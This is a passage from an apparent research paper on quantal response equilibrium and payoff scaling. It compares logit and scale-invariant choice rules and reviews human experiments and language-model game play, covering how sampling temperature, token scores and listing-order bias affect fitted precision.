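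QRE with constant precision therefore does not imply that every player errs less often when all payoffs rise. It does imply this in the prisoner's dilemma used here, where defecting earns at least 2s points more than cooperating, whatever the opponent does.

### Fewer mistakes or closer to Nash equilibrium

The solutions of Game A at different precisions also give its solutions at different payoff scales. If the players have λ = 0.1, Row plays Up 59.8 per cent of the time at the original payoffs, 89.4 per cent when the payoffs are ten times as large and 60.7 per cent when they are a hundred times as large. The frequency of Up peaks at about 89.6 per cent, when λs = 1.15.

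Row's Nash probability is 50 per cent, so the first tenfold increase in payoffs moves Row's play away from Nash equilibrium and the second moves it back towards it. Row's error rate does the opposite, falling from 40.2 to 10.6 per cent of choices and then rising to 39.3 per cent. In this game, Row's error rate and Row's distance from the Nash probability always add up to one half, so one rises whenever the other falls. Column's error rate and distance from Nash equilibrium fall together.

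Errors need not become rarer, but the losses from them do become small relative to the payoffs. A logit player with two actions loses Δ/(1 + e^(λΔ)) points on average per choice, where Δ is the payoff gap. At any payoff scale, this average loss is at most about 0.28/λ, because a larger gap makes each mistake lose more points but happen less often. With λ = 0.1 the limit is 2.8 points, and Row's average loss in Game A is 1.6 points when the top prize is 9, 2.3 when it is 90 and 1.7 when it is 900.

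Over part of the range, QRE predicts that raising the payoffs moves Row's play away from 50–50. An experimenter who compared Row's play only with the Nash probability could easily mistake this for worse play. To find out whether Row is making fewer mistakes, the experimenter has to work out which action was better against the probabilities Column actually used.

### The premise that precision stays constant

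All of these predictions assume that λ stays the same while s changes. The definition of QRE does not guarantee this, and none of the four axioms of Goeree and colleagues concerns scale. Choices at a single scale reveal only the product λs. If players' precision fell to a quarter when their payoffs quadrupled, they would play Game C exactly as they had played Game A. A test of the scale prediction is therefore a joint test of the logit response and of constant precision, and an analyst who estimates a new λ at each scale is no longer testing that prediction.

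Assuming that λ stays constant as payoffs grow is quite demanding. The disturbance in a player's perception of a payoff has a standard deviation of 1.28/λ points, so a player with λ = 1 must typically misjudge a payoff by 1.28 points whether the top prize is 9 or 9,000. This is reasonable if the disturbance is something like a passing whim worth a fixed number of points to the player. It is less reasonable if the disturbance comes from rough arithmetic, where errors tend to grow with the numbers. If they grow in exact proportion, multiplying every payoff by s divides λ by s, and the predicted choice probabilities don't change.

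There is an argument for a constant λ in the way Dale Stahl derived the logit response in 1990, which *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* cites. Suppose accuracy is costly, and a player chooses the probability P of the better action to maximize

sΔP + H(P)/λ,

where H(P) = −P ln P − (1 − P) ln(1 − P) is the entropy of the choice, a measure of its randomness. Setting the derivative to zero gives ln(P/(1 − P)) = λsΔ, which is the logit response. Here 1/λ is the price of accuracy in payoff points, and λ stays constant if that price does not depend on the stakes. But *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* also calls this cost function somewhat arbitrary, and a different one would lead to a different response.

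Precision sometimes carries over from one game to another. Goeree and colleagues (2018) applied the same precision, λ = 0.4, to two experiments by Cooper and colleagues. In a prisoner's dilemma, QRE predicts cooperation 22 per cent of the time, and people cooperated 20 to 25 per cent of the time. In a battle-of-the-sexes game, where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, QRE predicts that players choose their less preferred action about 40 per cent of the time, and people chose it 37 per cent of the time. The top payoffs were 10 and 6, so this is evidence for constant precision only across games of similar size. Goeree and colleagues see no prior reason to expect one experiment's λ to work in another with different subjects and payment rules.

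### Choice rules that do not depend on scale

Some alternatives to the logit also make better actions more likely but predict that the scale of the payoffs has no effect. The simplest is Luce's rule, which sets choice probabilities in proportion to expected payoffs. In Game A, it gives q = 1 − p for Column and p = 9q/(1 + 8q) for Row, so p = 0.75 and q = 0.25. Quadrupling a player's payoffs multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of that player's choice probability by four, so the solution is the same in Games B and C.

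Another way to remove the effect of scale is to normalize the payoffs before applying the logit. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, set the utility of the worst outcome in a game to 0 and that of the best to 1. Doing this separately for each player and each scale gives Game A and Game C the same normalized payoffs, and so the same predictions. λ is then a pure number that measures precision relative to the range of payoffs.

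*Stochastic Equilibria* (Friedman, 2022) proves that no regular quantal response can both depend only on payoff differences, as the logit does, and stay the same when every payoff is multiplied by the same positive number. Suppose a player has two actions, with payoffs of 3 and 1, and both payoffs double to 6 and 2. If only the difference matters, 6 and 2 must produce the same choices as 5 and 1. But 5 and 1 differ from the original payoffs only in that the better action has improved, so responsiveness requires the player to choose it more often. Doubling the payoffs must therefore change the choices.

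Replacing the logit with the probit or another standard distribution of independent, identically distributed disturbances does not remove the sensitivity to scale, because all such models depend only on payoff differences. Friedman also showed that if a rule of this kind hardly responds to scale, it must hardly respond to payoff differences either, and so is close to random choice. A rule that is unaffected by scale must therefore respond when every payoff rises by the same amount, as Luce's rule does.

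Friedman's alternative, noisy belief equilibrium, moves the noise from actions to beliefs. Players always choose the best response to their forecast of the opponent's behaviour, but that forecast varies randomly around the truth. In Game A, Row plays Up when Row forecasts Left with a probability above 10 per cent. Multiplying all of Row's payoffs does not change that threshold, so it does not change Row's choices. Raising only the prize of 9 lowers the threshold and makes Row play Up more often, as in QRE.

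| Rule | Game A: Up, Left | Game B: Up, Left | Game C: Up, Left | Responds to payoff gaps | Responds to scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, λ = 1 | 0.894, 0.313 | 0.690, 0.180 | 0.742, 0.126 | yes | yes |
| Luce's rule | 0.750, 0.250 | 0.750, 0.250 | 0.750, 0.250 | yes | no |
| Logit on normalized payoffs, λ = 4 | 0.647, 0.236 | 0.647, 0.236 | 0.647, 0.236 | yes | no |
| Noisy beliefs* | 0.724, 0.168 | 0.724, 0.168 | 0.724, 0.168 | unless one action is dominated | no |
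| Noisy Nash, equilibrium play 47 per cent of the time | 0.500, 0.312 | 0.500, 0.312 | 0.500, 0.312 | no | no |

*Each forecast adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the log-odds of the opponent's true probability.

So if mistakes turn out to be rarer when they lose more points, that would count against noisy Nash, but it would not favour the logit over Luce's rule or the normalized logit. Only a change of scale distinguishes the logit from those two. Identical play in Games A, B and C would contradict the logit with constant precision, but it would not show that players ignore payoff gaps.

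Noisy beliefs alone can't produce errors in games with a dominant action. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the best response to every forecast, so the model predicts no cooperation. Friedman adds trembles, which are random errors that occur with a fixed probability regardless of payoffs. Even with trembles, as Friedman acknowledges, the model can't explain behavior in a trust game where the second mover picks one of two known payoffs. People picked the lower payoff more often when the difference was small, which noise in forecasts can't explain.

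Both beliefs and actions may be noisy. In *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, Friedman and Ward asked people several times, without feedback, what they expected opponents to do in the same game. Most gave varying answers, and in the model Friedman and Ward fitted, noise in beliefs was as important as noise in actions. If so, raising the payoffs can remove only part of the randomness. With the noisy beliefs in the table, play in Game A would approach 0.724 and 0.168 as s increased and errors in action disappeared, rather than the Nash equilibrium of 0.5 and 0.1.

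### When larger payoffs bring less and less utility

The calculations so far treat a payoff of 36 as four times as good as a payoff of 9. Economists often assume instead that the utility of a payoff x is x^(1−r), where r measures risk aversion and r = 0 is the linear case. Multiplying the payoff by s then multiplies its utility by s^(1−r), so the effective precision grows from λ to λs^(1−r).

In the 2002 study of matching-pennies games, Goeree and colleagues estimated r at 0.42, 0.43 and 0.44 from three sets of experiments. At r = 0.43, quadrupling the payoffs multiplies the effective precision by only 2.2, and increasing them 1,000 times multiplies it by 51. The player who erred 10 per cent of the time would err 0.8 per cent of the time if the payoffs were quadrupled, compared with 0.015 per cent under linear utility.

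Curvature also changes the game itself. Row's prize of 9 is now worth 3.5 units of utility, which moves Column's Nash probability of playing Left from 0.10 to 0.22 at every scale. With λ = 1 per unit of utility, the logit QRE are:

| | Game A | Game B | Game C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays Up | 0.694 | 0.640 | 0.689 |
| Column plays Left | 0.404 | 0.350 | 0.303 |

Row's play is nearly the same in Games A and C because Row's probability rises and then falls back between the two scales. A researcher who looked only at Row might conclude that scale has no effect, even though both players are logit responders with constant precision. Column's play changes by 10 percentage points, compared with 19 under linear utility.

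At r = 1, the power is usually replaced with the logarithm. Multiplying every positive payoff by s then adds ln s to each utility, which leaves the logit choice probabilities unchanged. When payoffs are certain, the logit rule becomes the power version of Luce's rule, with λ as the exponent. When r is above 1, utility gaps shrink as payoffs grow, so players make more mistakes at higher stakes.

Curvature makes λ even harder to compare between studies. In one game that Goeree and colleagues analysed, payoffs ran from 10 to 370. At r = 0.44, that 360-point range shrinks to about 24 units of utility, so the same amount of noise would be 15 times as large relative to the payoffs, which is why they normalized.

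### Thinking harder when more is at stake

Higher stakes might also reduce mistakes by making players put in more effort. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* describes a variant of QRE in which each player chooses λ and has an amount proportional to λ² deducted from its payoff. Suppose two options differ by 1 point and the deduction is set so that the player picks λ = 1. If the payoffs double, the player raises λ to 1.3. If they quadruple, λ is 1.1, and at ten times the original payoffs it is 0.7, because a player who is almost always right gains little from extra precision. The error rate falls throughout, from 27 per cent to 7, 1.3 and 0.13 per cent. With λ fixed at 1, it would fall to 12, 1.8 and 0.005 per cent. Adjusting effort therefore makes errors respond more strongly to stakes at first but less strongly later.

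In *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, Alaoui and Penta (2014) model players who calculate best responses correctly, without random choice errors, but may stop reasoning too early about what the opponent will do. In one of their games, each of two players names a whole number from 11 to 20 and receives that many tokens. Naming exactly one less than the opponent earns a bonus of at least 20 tokens, and naming the same number earns both players 10 more. Someone who ignores the opponent says 20. One step of reasoning leads to 19, which undercuts 20. A second step leads to 18, and so on down to 11. When both players name 11, neither can gain by changing.

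Each further step takes mental effort, and its value depends on the game's payoffs. The player stops when the next step would take more effort than it is worth. Suppose the effort of successive steps is equivalent to losing 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81 tokens, and each step is worth 5 tokens. The player takes two steps. If all payoffs quadruple, a step is worth 20 tokens and the player takes three. At ten times the payoffs, a step is worth 50 tokens and the player takes four. The player also takes three steps when payoffs only double and a step is worth 10 tokens, so going from double to quadruple payoffs doesn't change the number of steps.

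Behaviour in this model therefore stays the same over ranges of s and jumps between them, whereas the logit response changes smoothly. Reasoning further also does not always change a player's choice. Someone who has worked out three steps but expects the opponent to say 20 still says 19. In an experiment by Alaoui and Penta, people chose as if they had reasoned further when the reward for correct reasoning went up. The experiment raised only that reward, not every payoff, so it does not isolate the effect of the scale factor.

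This account and QRE make different predictions for the prisoner's dilemma. Defecting is the best response to any action, so a single step of reasoning is enough to find it. Under this account, once the stakes are high enough to justify that step, raising them further should not change the cooperation rate, whereas in QRE with constant precision the rate keeps falling towards zero.

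## What people do when the stakes rise

McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber had people play Games A, B and C for money to test whether behaviour changes with the size of the payoffs as logit QRE predicts. In each of eight sessions, 12 Caltech students played two games 50 times each. One point was worth 10 cents. Row's top prize was 90 cents in Games A and B and $3.60 in Game C, while Column's prize was 10 cents in Game A and 40 cents in the other two.

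With a common λ, QRE predicts clearly different play in the three games. The students played them almost identically:

| | Game A | Game B | Game C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row played Up | 0.643 | 0.630 | 0.594 |
| Column played Left | 0.241 | 0.244 | 0.257 |
| Cents Row lost on average by playing Down | 14 | 14 | 63 |
| Cents Column lost on average by playing Left | 3 | 10 | 8 |

The losses follow from the frequencies in the first two rows. In Game A, for example, Up was worth 1.41 points more than Down against a Column player who chose Left 24.1 per cent of the time.

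The results supported part of the theory. In all three games, Row played Up more than half the time and Column played Left between 10 and 50 per cent of the time, as every regular QRE requires. At least two-thirds of the tests of predictions that did not concern payoff magnitude were statistically significant, but none of the four predictions about magnitude had statistically significant support.

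The failure is clearest for Row in Games A and C. Playing Down cost Row more than four times as much money in Game C as in Game A, yet Row played it slightly more often, 41 per cent of the time compared with 36. A logit player with the precision that fits Row's choices in Game A would have played Down only 7 per cent of the time in Game C. This comparison uses Column's actual play in both games, so the result is not due to feedback between the players, which can hide an effect of scale in equilibrium.

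When McKelvey and colleagues fitted a separate λ to each game, they got 5.38 for Game A, 0.75 for Game B and 1.97 for Game C, although the theory predicts one common value. Even the separate values fit poorly. At λ = 5.38, QRE predicts that Column plays Left 11 per cent of the time in Game A, less than half the observed rate. Row's choices against Column's actual play in that game imply a λ of about 0.4, and Column's choices imply about 4, so a single λ cannot describe both players.

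### People with different precision

One reason for such results could be that people differ in how precisely they respond to payoffs. McKelvey and colleagues extended QRE to allow for this, and the extended version fitted significantly better. They estimated a distribution of precision for each game, with central values of 4.48 in Game A, 1.35 in Game B and 1.12 in Game C.

If choices were scale invariant, quadrupling every payoff would cut λ to a quarter, which matches the fall in the central value from 4.48 in Game A to 1.12 in Game C. Game B is also consistent with scale invariance. Only Column's payoffs are larger there, so Row's λ would stay at 4.48 and Column's would fall to 1.12, and a single estimate for both roles should lie between the two. However, the estimated spread of precision also differs between the games, so the match between central values does not establish that each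 person's precision fell to a quarter.

Differences between people can also hide a real scale effect. Suppose 60 per cent of a group have λ = 10, 40 per cent have λ = 0.1, and one action is better than another by 1 point. The precise players almost never err and the imprecise ones err 47.5 per cent of the time, so the group's error rate is 19 per cent. If the payoffs quadruple, the precise players have almost no errors left to eliminate and the imprecise ones still err 40 per cent of the time, so the group's error rate falls only to 16 per cent. In a group of identical logit players who began at 19 per cent, it would fall to 0.3 per cent.

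As in the earlier example with two kinds of player, a single λ fitted to the mixed group falls as the payoff gap widens. Here it falls from 1.45 to 0.41, a factor of 3.5, which is close to the factor of 4 that scale invariance implies.

Golman (2011) proved in *Homogeneity Bias in Models of Discrete Choice with Bounded Rationality* that this bias always has the same direction. When people with different values of λ choose between two actions, the single λ that reproduces their combined choices is lower than their average λ. This is because each increase in λ raises the probability of the better action by less than the one before, so people above the average λ raise the group's accuracy by less than people below it reduce it. The bias disappears when the payoff gap is very small. As the gap grows, the single λ falls towards that of the least precise person in the group.

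With more than two actions, the bias is common but not certain. Golman simulated 8,013 such cases and found the fitted λ below the true average in 93 per cent of them. Across all the simulations, the fitted λ was 85 per cent of the true average.

Golman also shows that a single λ fitted at one payoff scale can predict errors badly at another. In a 1972 experiment by Guyer and Rapoport, people played a game in which one action always paid 1 point more than the other, and they chose it 90 per cent of the time. If everyone had the same λ, it was 2.2. But a group in which half the people had a λ of 1.39 and the other half a λ of 461 would also have chosen it 90 per cent of the time. If the payoffs were a hundred times smaller, the identical players would err 49 per cent of the time and the mixed group 25 per cent. Fitting a single λ to the mixed group at that smaller scale would give 108.

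Guyer and Rapoport's result supports one prediction about the smaller game, which is that the error rate should be at least 10 per cent. Whatever the mixture of people, those who respond to payoff gaps with constant precision should err at least as often when the payoffs shrink. Pooling the choices of different language models creates the same problem as pooling those of different people.

Differences between people are therefore a good reason to expect a smaller scale effect than the standard calculation gives. But they do not reconcile constant precision with the results from Games A, B and C. The extended model already allows for these differences, and if each person had kept the same precision, the central value of precision should have been about the same in all three games.

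### A prize forty times as large

Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves (2020), in *Incentives and Strategic Behaviour*, did find that the size of the stakes had an effect. They recruited 834 people online in 2020 and repeated the experiment with 880 more for a revised version of the paper in 2026. Each person played one game once for money, after two unpaid practice rounds.

The payoffs in the table were percentage chances of winning a prize. Someone who earned 40 had a 40 per cent chance of winning the prize and otherwise received $2.00. The prize was $2.50 for some participants and $22.00 for others, so the amount at stake was either 50 cents or $20. Everyone saw the same payoff table, so the participants with the large prize could not have been reacting to bigger numbers in it, as the students in Game C might have been.

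This design also limits the effect of risk aversion. Because there are only two possible outcomes, a curved utility function changes the value of winning but not the relative sizes of the payoff gaps. With the curvature of r = 0.43 that Goeree and colleagues estimated in their matching-pennies study, the large prize still adds about 21 times as much utility as the small one.

The two games each had four actions. The cells list a player's own payoffs when the opponent chooses action 1, 2, 3 or 4, in that order.

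| Own action | 2-Step game | 3-Step game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40, 70, 80, 10 | 40, 70, 10, 10 |
| 2 | 30, 40, 70, 80 | 30, 40, 70, 10 |
| 3 | 20, 30, 40, 70 | 20, 30, 40, 70 |
| 4 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 10, 20, 30, 40 |

In both games, action 3 dominates action 4, meaning it pays more whatever the opponent does. In the 2-Step game, action 2 also dominates action 3, so a player who expects the opponent to avoid actions 3 and 4 should choose action 1, which is the Nash equilibrium. Reaching the equilibrium in the 3-Step game takes another round of reasoning, because action 2 becomes better than action 3 only once the player has ruled out action 4 for the opponent.

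Raising the prize for everyone would have changed both a player's own incentives and the opponent's behaviour. To separate the two, Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves had some participants play for the large prize against the choices of people playing for the small one. The next table compares these participants with others who faced the same opponents but played for the small prize themselves. The chance of winning follows from how often those opponents chose each action.

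| Action | 2-Step: chance of winning | Small prize | Large prize | 3-Step: chance of winning | Small prize | Large prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 32% | 50% | 34% | 14% | 14% |
| 2 | 46% | 40% | 35% | 48% | 32% | 43% |
| 3 | 33% | 17% | 9% | 37% | 43% | 37% |
| 4 | 21% | 11% | 6% | 25% | 11% | 6% |

In each game, participants most often chose the second-best action when the prize was small and the best action when it was large. Across all the opponents they faced, participants with the large prize made the best response 20 percentage points more often in the 2-Step game and 13 points more often in the 3-Step game. They chose dominated actions 13 and 5 points less often, respectively.

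Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves report that the larger prize led participants in the 3-Step game to make fewer mistakes, but not to choose the equilibrium action, action 1, more often. So few opponents had reasoned as far as the equilibrium that action 1 won only 34 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for action 2.

These results contradict noisy Nash, noisy beliefs and the logit with normalized payoffs, which all predict that the size of the prize has no effect. Without that normalization, the logit predicts the right direction, but with constant precision it predicts a far larger effect. In the 3-Step game, 87 participants with the small prize chose action 3 and 22 chose action 4, or about four to one. With the large prize, the numbers were 82 and 13, or about six to one. Raising the stakes by only a third would move a logit player's odds from four to one to six to one. A fortyfold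 increase would raise the odds to the fortieth power and practically eliminate action 4.

Some of the shortfall could again come from differences between people. If a quarter of the participants had picked at random regardless of the prize, their choices of action 4 would alone account for the 6 per cent that remained. The reduction in this error was also less stable than the other effects. Against the same opponents, the larger prize cut the error rate from 15 to 7 per cent in the 2020 sample, but only from 6 to 5 per cent in the 2026 sample.

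### Better beliefs and longer thought

Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves also asked participants how likely they thought their opponents were to choose each action. Participants chose the best response to their stated beliefs 40 to 50 per cent of the time with the small prize and 60 to 70 per cent with the large one. Someone choosing at random would have done so 25 per cent of the time.

In every treatment, people chose an action more often the better it was according to their stated beliefs. This was not true when Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves ranked the actions by how well they did against opponents' actual choices. A logit model that used stated beliefs fitted the data better than one that used the actual frequencies of opponents' choices, with a mean squared error more than 40 per cent lower. In both models, the estimated response to payoffs was stronger with the larger prize.

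People made quantal responses, but to forecasts that were often wrong, which conflicts with QRE's equilibrium assumption that beliefs are correct on average. In the 2-Step game with large prizes for both players, participants thought on average that 34 per cent of their opponents would choose action 1, but 57 per cent did. Participants forecast more accurately when their own prize was larger and less accurately when their opponents' prize was larger. They expected opponents with more at stake to play better but underestimated how much better.

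The larger prize raised response times by 40 to 45 per cent, which suggests that participants put in more effort. People who took longer also played best responses more often, but this correlation may arise because people who understand such games better are also more willing to spend time on them. The stakes rose fortyfold, so if each doubling raised response times by the same proportion, it added about 7 per cent.

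The evidence fits less well with Alaoui and Penta's account of effort, in which a player takes another step of reasoning whenever it is worth the effort. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves calculated that, if players value a step by the most it could gain them, actions 3 and 4 should each be equally common in the two games when the prize is the same. Participants chose action 3 more than twice as often in the 3-Step game as in the other. Another way of valuing a step might fit the data better.

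These findings may not hold for very large sums. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves cite experiments on memory and reasoning in which people performed worse when they could win a month's salary or more. QRE with constant precision cannot produce such a decline in a game with a dominant action.

### Fivefold payoffs and the centipede game

Pulford, Colman and Loomes (2018), in *Incentive Magnitude Effects in Experimental Games*, found nothing comparable when they multiplied payoffs by five. They gave 94 students and employees at the University of Leicester twelve games with three or four actions each. Half saw payoffs of £0 to £5, and the other half saw payoffs of £0 to £25. At the end, a random draw selected one game for payment, which paid an average of £3.44 in the first group and £17.45 in the second.

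The two groups did not differ significantly in any of the twelve games. The reasons they gave for their choices did not differ either, except that the group with larger payoffs was less likely to report having aimed for the highest number in the table.

With 47 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Even a shift of 20 percentage points in one game, as large as the biggest effects of the fortyfold prize, would have been significant only about half the time. A shift of that size in all twelve games should have produced several significant results, but there were none. The logit model with constant precision often predicts much larger shifts. If people chose the better of two actions 60 per cent of the time at the original payoffs, they would choose it 88 per cent of the time at five times those payoffs, provided their opponents played as before.

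But errors are hard to identify in these games. None of the twelve had a dominant action, so the best choice depended on what the player expected the opponent to do. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly also included avoiding a payoff of zero and maximizing the total for both players. Someone who follows either aim without error has no reason to choose differently when all the payoffs are five times as large.

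Pulford and colleagues note that their result fits earlier findings of weak incentive effects. Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth reviewed 74 experiments in 1999, most of them on individual decisions, and in most of them larger incentives did not change average performance. When incentives did have an effect, they usually made responses less variable. Noise can change without changing the average, so the unchanged averages are weaker evidence against a theory of random errors than they first appear. Peter Moffatt's analysis of choices between lotteries also suggests that money has a small effect. In Moffatt's model, as Pulford and colleagues report it, doubling the incentives lengthens decision time by 2.8 per cent, while doubling the complexity of the problem lengthens it by almost 40 per cent.

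The centipede game, in which players take turns deciding whether to end the game, provides evidence on the other side. Continuing increases the total payoff but allows the next player to stop and take the larger share. In Nash equilibrium the first player stops at once, because everyone expects the next player to stop. People playing for ordinary sums usually continue for a while. *Effects of Financial Incentives on the Breakdown of Mutual Trust* (Parco, Rapoport and Stein, 2002) describes earlier experiments by the same research group, in which people playing in threes for unusually large sums came close to the equilibrium as they repeated the game with changing partners. When Parco and colleagues reduced the stakes, people played differently.

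Play moves toward Nash equilibrium as the stakes rise, but fewer errors are only one possible explanation. Players may let the game continue out of generosity, or because they are betting that the others will do the same. If people value generosity at a roughly fixed amount of money, large enough payoffs will outweigh it, and they will stop earlier without becoming any more precise. Repetition also matters, because players could learn when their partners tended to stop.

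### Noise that depends on the game

How much people lose by making a mistake also varies from game to game, because the payoff gaps between actions differ. There is much more evidence on this variation than on the effect of multiplying payoffs. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, collected 93,460 choices from 4,673 people in 2,416 games with two actions for each player. The payoffs were whole numbers from 1 to 50, each point was worth 1 cent, and participants received no feedback between games.

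To find out how much of this behaviour was predictable, Zhu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how often people chose each action from the payoff table alone. They then scored each theory by how much of the network's improvement over random guessing it achieved. Nash equilibrium achieved 22 per cent, while a model with logit errors, risk aversion and a single step of reasoning about the opponent achieved 82 per cent. This model uses the same logit response as QRE, but its players do not forecast their opponents' errors correctly. Its score is strong evidence that people choose better actions more often and that the size of the payoff gap affects their choices.

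Holding precision fixed across games accounted for most of the remaining 18 per cent. Zhu and colleagues let a second neural network set the precision for each game, using only the payoff table. The score rose to 96 per cent in a version with two steps of reasoning, in which players' beliefs about their opponents' precision also varied by game. The models describe the average choices in each game, so differences between people do not explain the improvement.

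Zhu and colleagues then looked for features of the payoff tables that were associated with low precision and combined them into an index of complexity. These features include the number of steps of reasoning needed to reach the equilibrium, the difficulty of weighing one action's advantages against another's, and the inequality between the players' payoffs. The frequency of an action rose steeply with its advantage in expected payoff in games that scored low on the index, but much more gradually in games that scored high, so the same payoff gap led to more errors in the more complex games.

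Zhu and colleagues had derived the index from people's choices, so they tested it on 500 new games and 1,008 new people. Choices again followed payoff gaps less closely in games that scored high on the index. People also took longer over these games and were less certain that they had chosen well, although both correlations were modest, at 0.23 and 0.24.

The scale and variance of the payoffs also help to predict precision, as one would expect if noise depends partly on the size of the numbers. This is not a clean test of scaling, because games with larger payoffs also differed in other ways. The study does confirm that people's forecasts of their opponents' play are a weak point of QRE. The average precision of people's own choices was 9.28, but they acted as if their opponents' precision were only 1.09. Participants in Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves's study likewise expected their opponents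 to play worse than they did.

People's behaviour firmly supports quantal response when the scale of payoffs is fixed, but it supports the prediction about changing the scale only unevenly. Quadrupling the payoffs of Game A had no detectable effect on choices, and neither did multiplying the payoffs by five in the twelve games of Pulford and colleagues. The fortyfold increase in the prize reduced mistakes, but by much less than constant precision implies. A language-model agent whose error rate hardly changed with the scale factor would contradict logit QRE with constant precision, but it would behave much like the students who played Games A and C.

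## Where the randomness in a language model's choice comes from

Economists who fit QRE to human play never observe the random disturbance itself. They assume its shape and infer its size from people's mistakes. With a language model, the last step of a choice follows a known formula. The model calculates a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and a sampling program draws one token with probability proportional to the exponential of its score divided by the sampling temperature T. If the prompt asks for one letter, J or F, and we ignore the rare replies that give something else, the probability of J is

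P(J) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of J − score of F)/T)).

Sampling a token from a softmax at temperature T follows the logit response rule, with the gap between token scores in place of the gap between payoffs. It is equivalent to adding an independent extreme-value disturbance, multiplied by T, to each score and choosing the token with the highest total.

The logit curve, an assumption when applied to people, is built into how a language model picks a single-letter answer. The curve relates the model's choice to its scores for the letters, which may not track payoffs. The choices follow a logit curve in payoffs only if the gap between two letters' scores is proportional to the difference in their expected payoffs, and in most games working out that difference requires a forecast of the opponent's play. If the model reasons in writing first, the final letter is only the last of many random draws.

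### Sampling temperature and precision

With a score gap of 2 between two letters, the model picks the higher-scoring one 88 per cent of the time at temperature 1 and 98 per cent at temperature 0.5. If that letter stands for an action worth 1 point more, an analyst would estimate λ = 2 at temperature 1 and λ = 4 at temperature 0.5, although the model and its scores had not changed. At temperature 0 the program always picks the higher-scoring letter, so λ would be infinite even if the gap were tiny.

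The fitted λ is the score gap per payoff point divided by the temperature T, so two models can differ in λ just because their providers sample differently. Foster notes that commercial providers do not disclose all of their sampling settings. Scaling the payoffs for one model at a fixed temperature avoids the problem, because T is then the same for every score gap.

*Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model used a ball's colour to infer which of two boxes it came from. The fitted λ fell as the temperature rose from 0 to 0.5 to 1, which the paper presents as agreement with quantal response theory. But the sampling formula alone would produce this fall, regardless of how good the model was at the task.

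Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication*, varied the temperature in a bluffing game. Each player receives a private number from 1 to 6, claims that number or a higher one, and decides which of the opponent's claims to challenge. Claude Haiku 4.5 played ten games against itself at each of four temperatures. When its number was 3 or lower, it bluffed this often:

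| Temperature | Bluff rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 57.0% | 5.0 points |
| 0.5 | 64.5% | 4.6 points |
| 0.7 | 49.5% | 4.9 points |
| 1.0 | 55.4% | 4.9 points |

In the first version of their paper, Pechon-Elkins and Chun took the lack of a trend as a sign that the model's play came from reasoning rather than sampling noise. In the revised version, they call the experiment underpowered and say that separating λ from temperature would require access to the token scores.

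The experiment had little chance of detecting an effect of temperature, because a score gap near zero stays near zero when the temperature changes. The margin of error puts the true bluff rate at temperature 1 between 46 and 65 per cent. Assuming a single score gap, the sampling formula predicts a rate between 36 and 89 per cent at temperature 0.3, so almost any result would have fitted the formula.

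Foster used open-weight models, whose temperature an experimenter can set directly, and collected 8,640 immediate answers at each temperature. In one version of the matching-pennies game, Gemma 4 chose Left 28.1 per cent of the time at temperature 0.25 and 29.4 per cent at 1.25. If the gap between the model's scores for the two options had been the same in every answer, the fivefold increase in temperature would have raised the share to 45.3 per cent.

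The share hardly moved because it is an average over prompts with different letters, listing orders and prize sizes, and Gemma answered most of them nearly the same way every time. Even at temperature 1.25, at least 95 per cent of its replies were the same for 162 of the 216 prompts across all the games. Much of the apparent noise in the average therefore comes from differences in its answers from one prompt to another. Qwen3.8 varied more in its answers to the same prompt. On average, the less common answer to a prompt made up 9.3 per cent of its replies at temperature 0.25 and 31.4 per cent at 1.25.

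Experimenters can read the model's probabilities directly instead of sampling. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) does this for the two actions, Take and Pass, at each of six decision points in a centipede game. A single prompt could then reveal an error probability of one in ten thousand, far too small to measure with samples of the usual size. The method would also allow a direct test of constant precision, under which doubling every payoff should double the score gap if the model's forecast of its opponent stays the same.

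### Whether scores follow payoffs

A language model's architecture doesn't make the score gap proportional to the payoff gap. Training raises the scores of tokens that are likely to come next or that earn a reward, and the payoffs in a prompt affect the scores only through what the model has learned to do with such numbers. For example, it might have learned to compare ratios. If the score gap depended on the logarithm of the ratio between two expected payoffs, the model would follow the power version of Luce's rule, which is scale invariant.

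Scores also respond to features of the prompt that have nothing to do with payoffs. In Foster's game with a base prize of $100 and a multiplier of 4, the payoffs are as follows, with Row's first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | $400, $100 | $100, $200 |
| Bottom | $100, $200 | $200, $100 |

If Column is equally likely to choose either action, Top is worth $250 to Row and Bottom $150. In all 480 replies where Gemma answered immediately as Row, it chose whichever action the prompt listed first. Half of the prompts list Top first, so the pooled share of Top was exactly 50 per cent. An analyst who fitted a logit response to that share would get λ = 0, which means completely random play, even though Gemma's answer to each prompt never varied.

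Raising the $400 prize to $800 widens the gap between Top and Bottom from $100 to $300. Gemma then chose Top 92 per cent of the time, including in most prompts that listed it second. The same analyst would now estimate λ at 0.008 per dollar. A simpler explanation is that Gemma has a bias towards the first action listed that outweighs a gap of $100 but usually not one of $300.

Some models do not choose more attractive options more often. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models chose between a smaller sum sooner and a larger sum later. A longer delay should require a larger premium, but most of the models did not choose this way. Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception, but its trade-off between delay and money changed when the experimenters switched its reasoning on or off.

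### Beliefs about the opponent

Foster read a sample of replies in which models reasoned before answering and found that Qwen3.8 predicted its opponent's play differently in the two roles. In five of its six sampled replies as Row, it treated Column's actions as equally likely and chose Top. In five of six as Column, it predicted that Row would try for the large prize, and it chose Right.

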